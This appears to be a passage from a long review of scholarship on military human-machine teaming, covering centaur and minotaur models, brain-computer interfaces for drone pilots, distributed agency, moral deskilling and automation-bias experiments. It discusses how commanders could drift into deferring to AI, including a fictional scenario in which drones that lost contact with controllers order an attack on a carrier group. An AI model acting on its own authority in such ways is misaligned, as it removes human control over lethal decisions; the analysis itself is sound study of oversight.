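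*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) describes people who work with opaque and autonomous systems as "handlers", who manage a system and steer it toward proper outcomes but often do not control it in real time. It rejects the centaur image for these systems but does not adopt the minotaur either. In his later view of chess, Kasparov similarly compares the human to a shepherd, who chooses the right program for a job and no longer helps it pick moves. A handler still directs the machine, but only in general terms, and may have little influence over any particular strike.

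### Other forecasts

The idea that people will lose control of military decisions is much older than modern AI. Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that the pace of battle would leave people so little time that armed forces would have to hand many decisions to machines. Sparrow and Henschke use this point to explain why minotaurs would beat centaurs. Adams's argument depends on speed, so it would hold even if robots became as nimble as people.

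Such forecasts have a mixed record. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) noted that analysts had predicted since the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat, and he thought they had exaggerated. This is less of a problem for Sparrow and Henschke than for enthusiasts of robot armies, because Sparrow and Henschke expect people to remain essential for physical tasks.

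Ken Payne of King's College London made a different forecast in 2020, after the head of Britain's armed forces speculated about an army with 30,000 robots. He started from "mosaic warfare", a concept from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, in which a tactical leader assembles forces from the reserves to beat the enemy at a particular moment. In Payne's version, both the leader and the forces are machines, and nobody asks a human for reinforcements because that would take too long. Commanders at brigade and division headquarters would mostly look after the reserve, a shift he called "rise of the loggie" (logistics officer). Senior leaders would be "before the loop", setting goals and rules of engagement ahead of the action.

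Payne expects machines to take over tactical leadership, as do Sparrow and Henschke, but they disagree about whom the machines will lead. Payne expects them to lead other machines as people move away from the fighting, while Sparrow and Henschke expect them to lead people, because robots cannot yet do soldiers' work. Payne also worries about where future generals would learn to lead if no junior officer ever led troops in combat. He calls his vision speculative and "far distant", and expects combat to remain human for a long time.

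Hill and Gerras, who teach at the U.S. Army War College, reach a similar conclusion by studying the person in the loop. They compare that person to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who stuffs chocolates into her hat when the conveyor belt moves too fast for her to wrap them. They argue that officers who cannot keep up with a machine's recommendations will improvise by bundling many decisions into one approval, accepting recommendations without proper scrutiny, or changing the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The machine would then be making most of the decisions, even with a human in the loop. More reliable software would strengthen the case for deference by Sparrow and Henschke's soldier, who defers because the machine is usually right, but it would not reduce the workload that leads these officers to defer.

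### Are robots still behind?

The claim that robots lag behind AI was reasonable in 2023, but it is the part of Sparrow and Henschke's case most likely to go out of date. Barry and Wilcox still accepted it in *Neocentaur*, published by the Modern War Institute in 2025. They cite the land-warfare analyst Jack Watling, who thinks autonomous systems are unlikely to match the movements of an infantry section in the foreseeable future. Watling's view is expert opinion rather than test data, and Barry and Wilcox rely partly on Sparrow and Henschke, so their agreement isn't much of an independent check.

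In Ukraine, Delta now supports supply missions by ground robots, according to UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*, so machines have taken over some of the hauling. But driving supplies forward is much easier than clearing a building, and Sparrow finds infantry combat the hardest job to imagine handing to robots.

Drones pose the bigger challenge to the premise. Ukrainian troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, nearly twice January's total, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The count includes enemy drones shot down as well as strikes on soldiers, vehicles, weapons and shelters. Sparrow and Henschke set drones aside as a misleading special case because flying is easy for machines. But in Ukraine, drones now do much of the killing in a land war, and they don't have to cross mud or climb stairs to do it. When a person steers the drone and picks the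 target, the team is a centaur, with a human head and a robot body.

AI's lead in thinking has also been uneven on the battlefield. UNITED24 Media cites the Ukrainian official Denys Shmyhal as saying that Delta's software identifies 70 percent of individual pieces of enemy equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds. That leaves 30 percent for people to find, and developers were still working on detection at night. Away from the battlefield, the lead looks more secure. Sparrow said in 2023 that he would once have expected good AI philosophy essays to be 30 years away, but ChatGPT was already outperforming many of his students.

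Better robots might not put people back in charge. Sparrow and Henschke suggest investing in them as one way to avoid minotaur warfare, but warn that software that can handle unpredictable terrain might also be better at planning and command. In that case, Payne's future would be more likely than theirs, and machines would have fewer human soldiers to direct.

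## The comparison with cyborg and augmented soldiers

If machines fight too fast for people to supervise them, an armed force can hand the decisions over to them, slow them down or speed up the people. Some military planners have proposed speeding people up by connecting their brains to the machines. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, argues that such a connection could turn a fighter pilot who supervises several armed drones into a follower of the AI.

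### Why connect a pilot's brain to a drone

Frank Kendall, then U.S. Air Force secretary, envisioned up to five drones flying alongside each fighter. The director of Boeing's drone-teaming program has acknowledged that the data the drones send back might overload the pilot. The pilot must also take in that data by eye and ear and respond by hand or voice, which is slower than the brain's own reactions. Air forces have long given pilots stimulants such as amphetamines, which keep them alert but do not speed up the flow of information between pilot and drone.

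A brain-computer interface passes signals between a brain and a machine, in one or both directions. When the user controls a machine, electrodes pick up the brain's electrical activity, and software filters the signal and matches patterns in it to commands. To send information to the user, the device stimulates particular parts of the brain. Surgeons can implant the electrodes, or the user can wear them on the scalp, which avoids surgery but gives a weaker signal because the skull muffles it. Either way, software has to infer what the user wants. Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a study for the research institute RAND, note that this software needs regular recalibration, partly because neurons move relative to the electrodes. A drone might therefore receive a command its pilot did not intend.

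An interface can also take authority away from the pilot. Enemark cites a report about Tempest, a fighter that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, whose helmet would monitor the pilot's brain signals. If the pilot lost consciousness or became overwhelmed by stress, "the AI could take over". That is sensible when the pilot is unconscious, but when the pilot is only stressed, software would determine whether a human is fit to command. It could do this without sending anything into the brain.

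### What planners predicted

*Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019) presents the findings of a year-long Pentagon study. The study group considered four technologies feasible by 2050: enhanced eyes, enhanced ears, programmed control of muscles, and two-way data transfer with the brain. It thought only the last would be revolutionary. It expected special forces, pilots, drone operators and intelligence personnel to be using brain implants by 2030, with wider use by 2050. The report includes a disclaimer that these findings are not official policy.

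The muscle-control system is a more literal case of a machine directing a person. Implants under the skin would stimulate a soldier's muscles with light, and a computer would move the limbs so that a novice could do a professional's job. The soldier could still think that the machine was doing something wrong, whereas Enemark worries about a pilot who could no longer make that judgment.

Binnendijk and colleagues tested demand for such devices in a one-day tabletop game in July 2018. Military and technical experts chose from a list of imagined interfaces for two urban missions, clearing a building and evacuating a casualty after an ambush. They found interfaces most useful when they helped with decisions, controlled machines directly or improved physical performance. The game's designers made up the capabilities, so the game shows what soldiers might want rather than what engineers can build.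 Even so, many of the players with operational experience said that a human with a rifle would still do the shooting inside the building, because the job needed judgment and accountability.

Enemark reports that in a 2021 joint paper on human augmentation, the British and German defense ministries predicted that within 30 years autonomous systems could greatly increase what one person can do in combat. They said this would depend on better interfaces, and that augmentation was likely to "play an important part".

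In 2026, most implants are still in clinical testing. Interfaces have enabled a tetraplegic man to stand, walk and climb stairs, and a healthy person to control several drones by thought. Sending information into the brain is harder. Binnendijk and colleagues describe experiments in which users felt touch through a prosthetic hand, and one in which a user received navigation information from a simulated light aircraft. Implants at that time had around 100 channels, while a DARPA program aimed to read from a million neurons and write to 100,000. Sending someone a direction to turn is far simpler than sending the reasons a building is a lawful target. The 2030 date in *Cyborg Soldier 2050* therefore looks optimistic, although better AI should help decode the signals.

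### How a supervisor could become a follower

Enemark accepts that an interface could save lives. If a drone's AI mistook an airliner for an enemy aircraft, a pilot with an interface might stop the attack sooner. His objection concerns the information coming back from the drone:

1. The drone's AI sends data directly into the pilot's brain, bypassing the senses and the screen.
2. With nothing between the AI's output and the pilot's own thoughts, the pilot comes to feel "at one" with the AI.
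3. The AI's conclusions no longer seem to come from something separate, so the idea of overriding them stops making sense to the pilot.
4. The pilot's moral judgment then has no independent influence on the drone. The pilot has become a follower, and the drone is no longer under meaningful human control.

Enemark calls this merging "cognitive convergence". He presents it as a risk posed by devices that do not yet exist and compares the result to Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur.

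The word "follower" is too mild for Enemark's pilot. A follower in the British Army's sense can challenge an order, partly because the follower knows that it came from somebody else. Enemark's pilot would lack that knowledge and so, in this one respect, would be less free than a private. The pilot might still reason well about everything else, including whether the war was just. The pilot would lose freedom only in decisions made with the AI, though some of these would be decisions to kill.

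Enemark also worries about captured pilots. A pilot with an implant might still be able to summon a drone strike from a cell, so the enemy could treat the pilot as a continuing threat and either kill them or remove the implant by force. Fear of hidden implants could then endanger even captured pilots who had none.

### The case for connecting the pilot

Other writers see the same technology as a way to preserve human control. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle argued in 2021 that networks of cyborg operators could bridge the responsibility gap, because a human would remain in the loop and apply legal and ethical judgment. Some Chinese and American scholars expect AI to make battle too fast for humans to make decisions. In a RAND study, Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that if these scholars are right, interfaces may be "the only way" for people to stay effectively involved. The researchers leave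 open whether people could make meaningful decisions at that pace even with an interface.

Interfaces that speed up only seeing and moving help most when the operator has least to think about. The airman who diverted a missile from a church in Kosovo did so about nine seconds after the picture cleared. He presumably spent most of that time working out what he was looking at and what to do about it. Even if an interface had saved him a full second of seeing and moving, he would still have needed the other eight. Saving a second would make a bigger difference to the operator of a C-RAM gun, who checks two facts and presses a button.

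They might also speed up some of the thinking. Latheef and Henschke (2020), in *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?*, cite research in which interfaces improved people's ability to detect targets in aerial pictures shown in rapid succession. This would help an officer find a vehicle, but deciding whether to destroy it with civilians nearby is a different task.

It is also uncertain whether the military wants a human supervisor. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports that DARPA's biological technology office has described its ultimate goal as "BCI-AI fusion", in which a person and an AI share control of a task. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle's account requires a human who can judge the machine's proposals and stop them. Someone who shares control might be able to do that, but only if the design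 lets them take back full control and they can still tell when to do so.

Enemark would instead require that pilots be able to control their drones without augmentation. He also doubts that armed forces will slow their AI down, since that could give an enemy the advantage. If unaided pilots cannot keep up and nobody will slow the drones, his rule means leaving some drones on the ground. This position is consistent, but he does not explain how to persuade an air force to accept it when it expects its enemy to fly such drones.

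### Drugs, consent and the right to refuse

Enemark's worry about interfaces draws on a similar, earlier worry about drugs. In 2008, Jessica Wolfendale argued that some performance-enhancing drugs might cause dissociation, leaving soldiers not fully aware of what they were doing and more likely to commit atrocities. A dissociated soldier may feel detached from their own act, whereas convergence would make Enemark's pilot feel that the machine's conclusion was the pilot's own. Because that pilot might sincerely report having made the decision, an air force could not rule out convergence by asking its pilots whether they felt in control.

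Latheef and Henschke begin with the more hopeful possibility that devices which improve memory, attention and vigilance could help soldiers make better moral decisions. They ask whether a soldier may then refuse such a device, and compare this to a choice of weapons. A soldier who is used to one weapon should still switch to another that works equally well against the enemy but is less likely to kill civilians. By the same reasoning, soldiers who decide whom to shoot might have a duty to accept an enhancement that improves those decisions.

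They reject another argument, that soldiers owe it to their enhanced future selves to accept enhancement, because the enhanced soldier would still be the same person and refusing would not wrong anybody else. They also limit the duty to devices that reliably improve moral decisions without serious side effects, and share other philosophers' doubts that existing technology is precise enough. One objection they cite is that current methods are "blunt instruments" whose effects are not specific to moral judgment.

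Whether a pilot should refuse an interface depends on how it affects the pilot's judgment, and philosophical argument alone cannot establish that. If Enemark is right about convergence, the interface would damage the judgment it is supposed to improve, and the pilot would have good reason to refuse it. But if Enemark is wrong and the interface gives pilots time to spare an airliner, the pilot might be obliged to accept it under Latheef and Henschke's argument.

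C. Anthony Pfaff of the U.S. Army War College doubts that soldiers can freely consent even when nobody orders them to accept. In his chapter of *Developing the Super Soldier* (2018), edited by Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal, he considers an enhancement that makes soldiers more likely to survive but may cause serious illness later. Accepting would be rational, but only because refusing means a greater chance of dying. His example is German soldiers who took the stimulant Pervitin despite knowing its dangers. One bomber pilot reasoned that a health scare hardly mattered to someone who might be shot down at any moment.

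Pfaff thinks commanders may sometimes override consent for defensive measures, such as pills against nerve gas, when everyone faces the same threat and would be better off protected. For offensive enhancements, he sets three conditions. Soldiers must be able to refuse, they must know the risks, and those who refuse must not have to face as much danger as those who accept. An interface for directing armed drones would usually count as offensive. Under the third condition, an air force could not send a pilot who had refused the interface into the same fight to direct the same five drones by touchscreen.

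Many officers also want a right to refuse. In *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 332 people, mostly military officers, who had attended Britain's staff college. About 74 percent agreed that personnel should be allowed to refuse an order to take enhancement pills, and 89 percent agreed that they should be free to decide whether to take part in research on neural implants. Respondents with more deployments supported both freedoms less. In separate workshops, officers considered that remotely manipulating a soldier's thinking or senses would violate autonomy. Only about a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and it excluded enlisted soldiers, who have less power to refuse.

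Even genuine consent would not answer Enemark's objection. A pilot could freely accept an implant and later be unable to question what it conveyed, just as someone can freely get drunk and then be unfit to drive. The earlier choice may make the pilot partly responsible for what follows, but it does not restore the pilot's judgment when the drone finds a target.

### Would the pilot really merge with the AI?

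Enemark cites no reports from people with brain implants to support the claim that a pilot would feel at one with the AI. Related evidence from prosthetics shows that people can become deeply attached to a machine. Sattler and colleagues recount research at Case Western Reserve University, where participants felt intense grief when they had to return advanced prosthetic hands, and some said this was worse than losing the original hand. Binnendijk and colleagues mention preliminary research on battlefield robots that found strong attachment and even a feeling of "self-extension into the robot".

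This evidence supports only part of the argument. A prosthetic hand is useful because it does what its owner wants, and a remotely operated robot also follows its operator's commands. Enemark's argument requires people to merge with something that tells them what is happening and what to do. Researchers could test this by giving people some wrong advice, either through a two-way interface or on a screen, and comparing how often they rejected it in each case.

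The merging might also take a long time. Emanuel and colleagues expected that soldiers with enhanced eyes would probably not experience the new data as ordinary sight and would have to learn to interpret a raw stream. The data might feel foreign at first, but practice could change this, much as a skilled reader stops noticing individual letters.

Even if the pilot did feel at one with the AI, overriding it could still make sense. People often overrule their own perceptions and impulses. A driver who sees water on a hot road knows that it is a mirage, and a soldier can resist an urge to shoot. But the driver knows which sights to distrust. If engineers warned pilots that the AI confuses airliners with bombers at long range, a pilot who could not tell which impressions came from the AI could not use the warning. This confusion seems a more plausible danger than a complete merging of minds,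 and it would be just as harmful. Engineers might reduce it by giving the AI's signals a distinctive feel, though noticing and checking them would take up some of the time the interface saved.

The same problem could arise between people. Binnendijk and colleagues describe a University of Washington experiment in which two people sent simple brain signals to a third while all three played a game like Tetris. Suppose soldiers could someday send suspicions this way, and one soldier sent another the sense that a man in a doorway was hostile. The second soldier can question a radio message, and investigators can trace it to its sender. But if the suspicion felt like the second soldier's own hunch, that soldier might shoot without realizing there was anyone to question. Investigators could reconstruct the exchange only if the system had kept a record.

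### Screens and headsets

The argument may not require an implant. Moreno and colleagues write that devices worn on the skin may be "functionally equivalent" to invasive ones if they modify cognition. They were discussing headsets that stimulate the brain, which an ordinary display does not do. But the infantry headset in Sparrow and Henschke's example comes fairly close to Enemark's interface, because it adds its warning to what the soldier sees. The soldier may see a dangerous man instead of seeing a man and reading a separate warning about him.

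A screen usually keeps the software's output and the officer's own knowledge further apart than an implant would. On Maven's map, an officer can see that the software added the yellow box around a truck, and can look at the original image or phone somebody near the truck. That advantage disappears if the officer has no time to check, or if every other source draws on the same software. The important difference is whether people can separate the machine's contribution from what they know independently, and an implant is only one of the things that could prevent this.

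People can also fail to override a machine that they know is separate from them, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Enemark says that overload and confusion can make operators feel they have no choice but to trust the system. Those operators might still wish afterward that they had stopped it, and training or more time might help the next crew do so. Neither would do much for a pilot who never thought of stopping.

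The arguments about consent apply to soldiers without implants too. If a headset warns of ambushes, a soldier who takes it off may be more likely to die, so being offered the headset is close to the kind of offer that Pfaff thinks soldiers cannot really refuse. Latheef and Henschke's comparison of weapons suggests that an officer would need a good reason to work without targeting software that reliably reduced civilian deaths.

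Software is easier to remove than an implant because removing it doesn't require surgery. An officer can take off a headset or close a program at the end of a shift. But a headquarters may find it harder to stop, because a small staff that relies on Maven to do the work of a much larger one cannot switch it off and do the same work by hand, even if everyone would prefer to.

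## The view that agency is shared and gradually weakened

Some writers think people are most likely to lose control of military decisions through small changes that each seem sensible. A headquarters could become unable to work without Maven even though it still had a human commander and nobody had decided to put the software in charge. These writers doubt that either side of a human-machine team simply leads the other. *The AI Commander* (2024), a book by James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, calls the contrast between autonomy and humans "a false dichotomy". Scharre called it "a false choice" in 2016, but he meant that armed forces should combine the two. Johnson doubts that combining them solves the problem, because working with the machine changes how people think.

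### Agency along a spectrum

Bode uses "agency" to mean the capacity to make choices and act. She argues that it becomes "distributed" when people work with AI, so that the officer's and the software's shares of a decision depend on how the two interact. Those shares could differ between two headquarters that use the same program.

Bode's "machine agency" is closer to influence than to moral agency. Much of this influence comes from other people, because engineers chose the training data and somebody labeled it. An officer who accepts the system's label for a truck is partly accepting the opinion of someone who labeled similar pictures years earlier.

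Her spectrum runs from arrangements in which the human has most of the room for choice to ones in which the machine does. She suggests that giving the machine more of that room may matter less when software processes data than when it nominates targets. Some air-defense systems are near the machine end of the spectrum. Their operators have only seconds to authorize a shot, which is too little time to assess a target critically.

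Both the design of a system and the way it is used can affect how much agency people keep. A map of everything the sensors have found lets an officer decide what to examine, while a list of the ten best targets leaves out the others. But an officer who has a day to study the list can still exercise a lot of judgment.

Armed forces usually plan human-machine teams by giving each task to whichever partner does it better. Bode objects that handing over a task can create new weaknesses, because somebody then has to monitor the machine. People are bad at this, and researchers have studied the problem since the Second World War. British naval radar operators, for example, missed more signals the longer they were on watch.

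A real headquarters contains many such teams. One program might find vehicles in drone video, another rank them and a third estimate the damage from a strike, with a different person checking each result. Bode fears that these networks dilute human choice further. Whether they do depends on the reviewers. Several reviewers are a better safeguard than one if they check independently, but may be a worse one if each assumes that somebody else has checked.

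She also argues that repeated practice can set standards without anyone writing a policy. If a staff spends thirty seconds on each target for a year and nothing obviously goes wrong, thirty seconds will come to seem normal.

Bode's most contestable claim is that a shift toward the machine reduces people's moral agency and may even destroy it. Influence alone would not do that. She attributes the loss to systematic, routine work with AI, which she says dehumanizes the people it is used against. Evidence could support or undermine this psychological claim.

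### An AI commander that nobody appointed

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Johnson describes how this drift could reach the top of an armed force. In what he calls the "AI commander" problem, AI becomes "a de facto strategic actor in war", either because people choose this or because they fail to notice it happening.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) starts from the American strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which people observe, orient, decide and act. Armed forces often treat the model as advice to complete these steps faster than the enemy. Johnson thinks this neglects orientation, the step in which people use their experience and culture to make sense of what they see. Orientation shapes the other steps, including what people look for next.

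Under a common division of labor, the machine predicts and the human judges. Johnson expects prediction and judgment to become harder to separate, because software that predicts which convoy carries missiles shapes how an officer sees every vehicle on the road before the officer makes a judgment. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" if it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out.

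Several pressures then weaken human agency further. Stressed officers with too much data let the machine do some of their thinking. Bureaucracies are slow to change course, and states fear that a rival will benefit from adopting AI first.

People also tend to treat machines as if they were human. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, expects this to be especially common among soldiers, who depend on close teams and have strong reasons to make sense of an opaque machine. They may mistake its speed and accuracy for tactical competence, make less effort themselves and blame the machine when something goes wrong. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, compares such soldiers to drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front than other drivers did.

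Those drivers are a good model for drift because nobody ordered them to take more risks. But brakes are very different from targeting software, and Johnson concedes that the evidence linking humanlike AI to riskier behavior and accidents is "anecdotal".

His fullest illustration is a fictional Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027, in which drones that have lost contact with their controllers order an attack on an American carrier group. The United States sends a bomber against a Chinese naval base, and China eventually detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. People still make the biggest decisions, but the drones' attack determines what they are deciding about. The drones gain their authority because a radio link fails, so the story shows how dangerous an AI commander could be but not how a staff would drift into having one.

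Johnson also claims that AI cannot replace command judgment. In 2022, he wrote that machines do well at narrow, stable tasks but lack the intuition and abductive reasoning to cope with surprises. Much of this is now as outdated as Barry and Wilcox's similar claim. His questions about which national interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace are less dated. A model can generate answers to them, perhaps wise ones, but an answer commits a country only if someone with authority adopts it.

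The worry about drift applies whether AI is good or bad at command. If AI lacks judgment, people who drift into following it would have a poor commander that nobody appointed. If its judgment becomes excellent, staffs will have better reasons to follow it, and the human commander may matter even less. Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, calls decision-support systems "active participants" in decisions and argues for designs that support human judgment without replacing it.

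### Losing judgment by not using it

Ringquist and Thompson (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that commanders may lose the skills they stop using. That loss would make drift harder to reverse. Both teach at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff School, and they base their argument on Aristotle's distinction between two kinds of ability. *Technē* is skill at producing something according to fixed rules, such as calculating where a shell will land. *Phronesis*, or practical wisdom, is the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to choose well. An officer uses it to notice that a convoy is moving slowly because families are walking beside it, and to ask what that means for the attack.

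Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by exercising them: "we become just by doing just acts". Ringquist and Thompson add that deferring is practice too, so an officer who keeps accepting recommendations without thinking about them is forming a habit of acceptance. They call the resulting loss "moral deskilling".

They think this can happen even if the AI's decisions are better than the officer's. They compare it to *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. A fast and technically correct answer is tempting now, while the harm comes later, perhaps when a commander has to plan without the software. They don't want officers to avoid AI, and say an officer who routinely ignores a tool that would improve decisions may lack prudence.

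Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, draw a similar conclusion from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz. He used *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, and thought experience helps to develop it. They also describe a danger to the whole force, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", in which staffs that use similar models may all miss the same deception at once, whereas officers who think differently can catch one another's mistakes.

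There is little evidence of such losses so far. Both articles argue from theory, and neither measures officers' judgment before and after they use AI. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israeli targeting in Gaza to show how much machines have sped up decisions, but they explicitly don't address whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill. The operations officer who told Barry and Wilcox that editing is easier than creating was describing a temptation, which is weaker evidence than an observed decline would be.

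The theory also allows for the opposite result. An officer who reviews fifty proposed targets in a shift makes more decisions than one who develops five from scratch. The additional decisions could give the officer practice at judging targets or merely at approving them, depending on how the officer handles each one and whether anyone later reports which decisions were wrong.

### Detached, injured or enmeshed

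Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, focuses more on what happens to the people in these teams. Armed forces often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good personnel whose institution has put them where they cannot exercise judgment properly. In Devitt's account, people deserve blame only if they know what is going on, can intervene and are free to decide. Software can undermine all three conditions by hiding information, raising the alarm too late or putting pressure on people to comply.

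Devitt's main example is a civilian case from 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because they distracted the test drivers, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The operator had been looking at a phone and took the legal blame, which Devitt treats as a case of the moral crumple zone. Devitt accepts that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash, but she faults Uber for setting up the job in a way that made inattention likely.

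Language models offer reasons in clear prose that suits the way people think, and Devitt worries that this makes people less inclined to question them. An officer might weigh the arguments for a strike and feel that they had deliberated, even though the model had selected every argument.

Devitt expects some cooked personnel to become morally disengaged and feel too little responsibility. Others are expected to suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. They may take on more responsibility than their small part in a large system warrants.

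Jonathan Alexander, a U.S. Navy officer, emphasizes moral injury in *Conscientious Centaurs*, his 2025 article for Marine Corps University about weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Scharre has suggested that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if such weapons did the killing. Alexander replies that operators may become morally "enmeshed" with their machines and feel guilty for what the machines do.

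Alexander draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool merge into a "collective" when they pursue a goal together. He also cites research on bomb-disposal crews in Iraq and Afghanistan. The crews named their robots, sometimes held rituals like funerals for destroyed ones, and asked technicians to repair a robot's original parts rather than replace them. A few soldiers put themselves in danger to protect a robot.

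His best argument, which doesn't depend on Latour or the robots, starts from a case described by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A truck driver, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. We expect the driver to feel terrible, and would think something was wrong with him if he didn't. An operator whose weapon kills civilians might feel the same, however little control they had. But this also means that an operator's guilt shows only that they still care about right and wrong, not that they were in control.

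Unlike Enemark's pilot, who can no longer tell the AI's conclusions from his own thoughts, Alexander's operator may know that the machine selected the target and still feel responsible.

Alexander and Johnson draw nearly opposite predictions from people's tendency to treat machines as persons. Johnson expects soldiers to blame the machine, while Alexander expects them to blame themselves. Both could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times.

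The closest data come from drone crews. One study that Alexander cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, although others found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6 percent of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and stresses that most have neither PTSD nor moral injury. Johnson adds that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they watch. This complicates Bode's claim about dehumanization, because it suggests that killing through a screen doesn't always numb people. But people chose the targets in those strikes, so the data are only weak evidence of how operators would react if software chose them.

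### Staffs, bombsights and catapults

Commanders have never made decisions entirely by themselves. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) calls much of the ethical anxiety about military AI "misplaced", because the dilemmas AI raises are "not wholly new" and continue a trend that includes long-range artillery and strategic bombing. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a similar progression from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when to release a bomb, to the satellite-guided bombs of the late 1990s, which only required the crew to enter coordinates.

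One of Kahn's examples is the launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. Pilots keep their hands off the stick during the launch because the computer sets the plane's angle more reliably than they can. In its manual, the Navy tells them to try to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely, but they are still responsible for the aircraft.

The launch shows that people can rightly defer to a machine and remain responsible. But controlling the plane's angle is pure *technē*. Everyone agrees on what a good launch is, and the pilot has no moral choice to make, unlike an officer choosing a target. Kahn accepts that people may hand over judgment they should keep and, much like Bode, locates the main danger in how people interact with machines.

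Human staffs are a better comparison. A chief of staff also decides what reaches the commander, and Ringquist and Thompson think AI can serve as "a trusted staff officer". But staff work trains future commanders too. A major who drafts options for a general learns how to choose between them, and may be a general in fifteen years. If software drafts the options instead, the general may get equally good advice while the major learns less.

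AI might also prompt people to use their judgment. Devitt describes how the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, analyzed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and identified several ways AI could help prevent them. AI could warn that civilians have entered the area, that the scene has changed since the last damage estimate, or that the vehicle in view may not be the one the force was tracking. It could also spot protected symbols that infrared sensors miss. Unlike a ranked list of targets, which mostly gives an officer reasons to go ahead, each warning gives the officer a reason to stop and look again.

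Christian Brose, whose book *The Kill Chain* Alexander quotes, hopes that machines will take over technical work and leave people more time to consider the ethics of war. Whether that happens depends on how headquarters staff use the time they save, since they could spend a spare hour examining three difficult targets or approving a hundred more easy ones.

### How to tell sharing from erosion

Bode proposes that armed forces map how their people work with AI and track whether agency is shifting toward the machine. How often people accept the AI's recommendations is an obvious measure but an ambiguous one, because acceptance could rise if the staff is getting careless or if the software is getting better.

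An inspector could tell these explanations apart by planting some bad recommendations among the real ones and by giving the staff other cases to handle without software. The invented figures below show two ways the staff might change over a year.

| | At the start | A year later: healthy sharing | A year later: erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recommendations accepted | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
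| Cases handled well without software, out of 20 | 15 | 15 | 8 |

The acceptance rate rises equally in both outcomes, so an army that recorded only that rate could not tell them apart. A staff might also keep catching planted errors but become slow or clumsy without the software. That staff would depend on the tool for labor but keep its judgment, and this dependence matters mainly if an enemy can cut off the tool. The inspector would also need to test a similar staff that had not used the software, because officers gain experience and change jobs during a year.

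Moral judgment is hard to score because experienced officers can disagree about whether a strike is justified. The inspector could instead record whether the staff noticed relevant facts, such as a school beside a weapons depot, and whether they could give reasons the software had not supplied. Noticing such facts is a large part of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

Devitt suggests interviewing operators about when they felt free to apply their own considerations and when that feeling stopped. People can be wrong about this, so their answers would be most useful alongside the test results. Operators who said they felt free throughout but missed most of the planted errors would be losing their judgment without knowing it.

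## Do people defer to AI? The experiments

Researchers have run tests much like the inspector's planted errors. They give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often people change their answers. Most of the volunteers have been civilians or cadets, and no lives depended on their choices, but the results still show some of the conditions that lead people to defer to a machine.

Automation bias can produce two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's bad advice. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a building that an officer never examines because the software has not marked it. The main military experiments test only errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about what officers overlook when the software gives no alert.

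### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants learned to compare three features of the wings and tail, then practiced five times with feedback. In each of ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

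People changed 23 percent of the answers on which they received advice. This figure understates the advice's influence, because the advice was random and there were only two options, so it agreed with a person's first answer about half the time. If people seldom changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they must have changed nearly half of the answers it disagreed with.

This deference is less surprising given how bad most participants were at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser who has supposedly had "extensive testing and training". People deferred less when they had more reason to trust themselves. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 percent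 for those with perfect scores.

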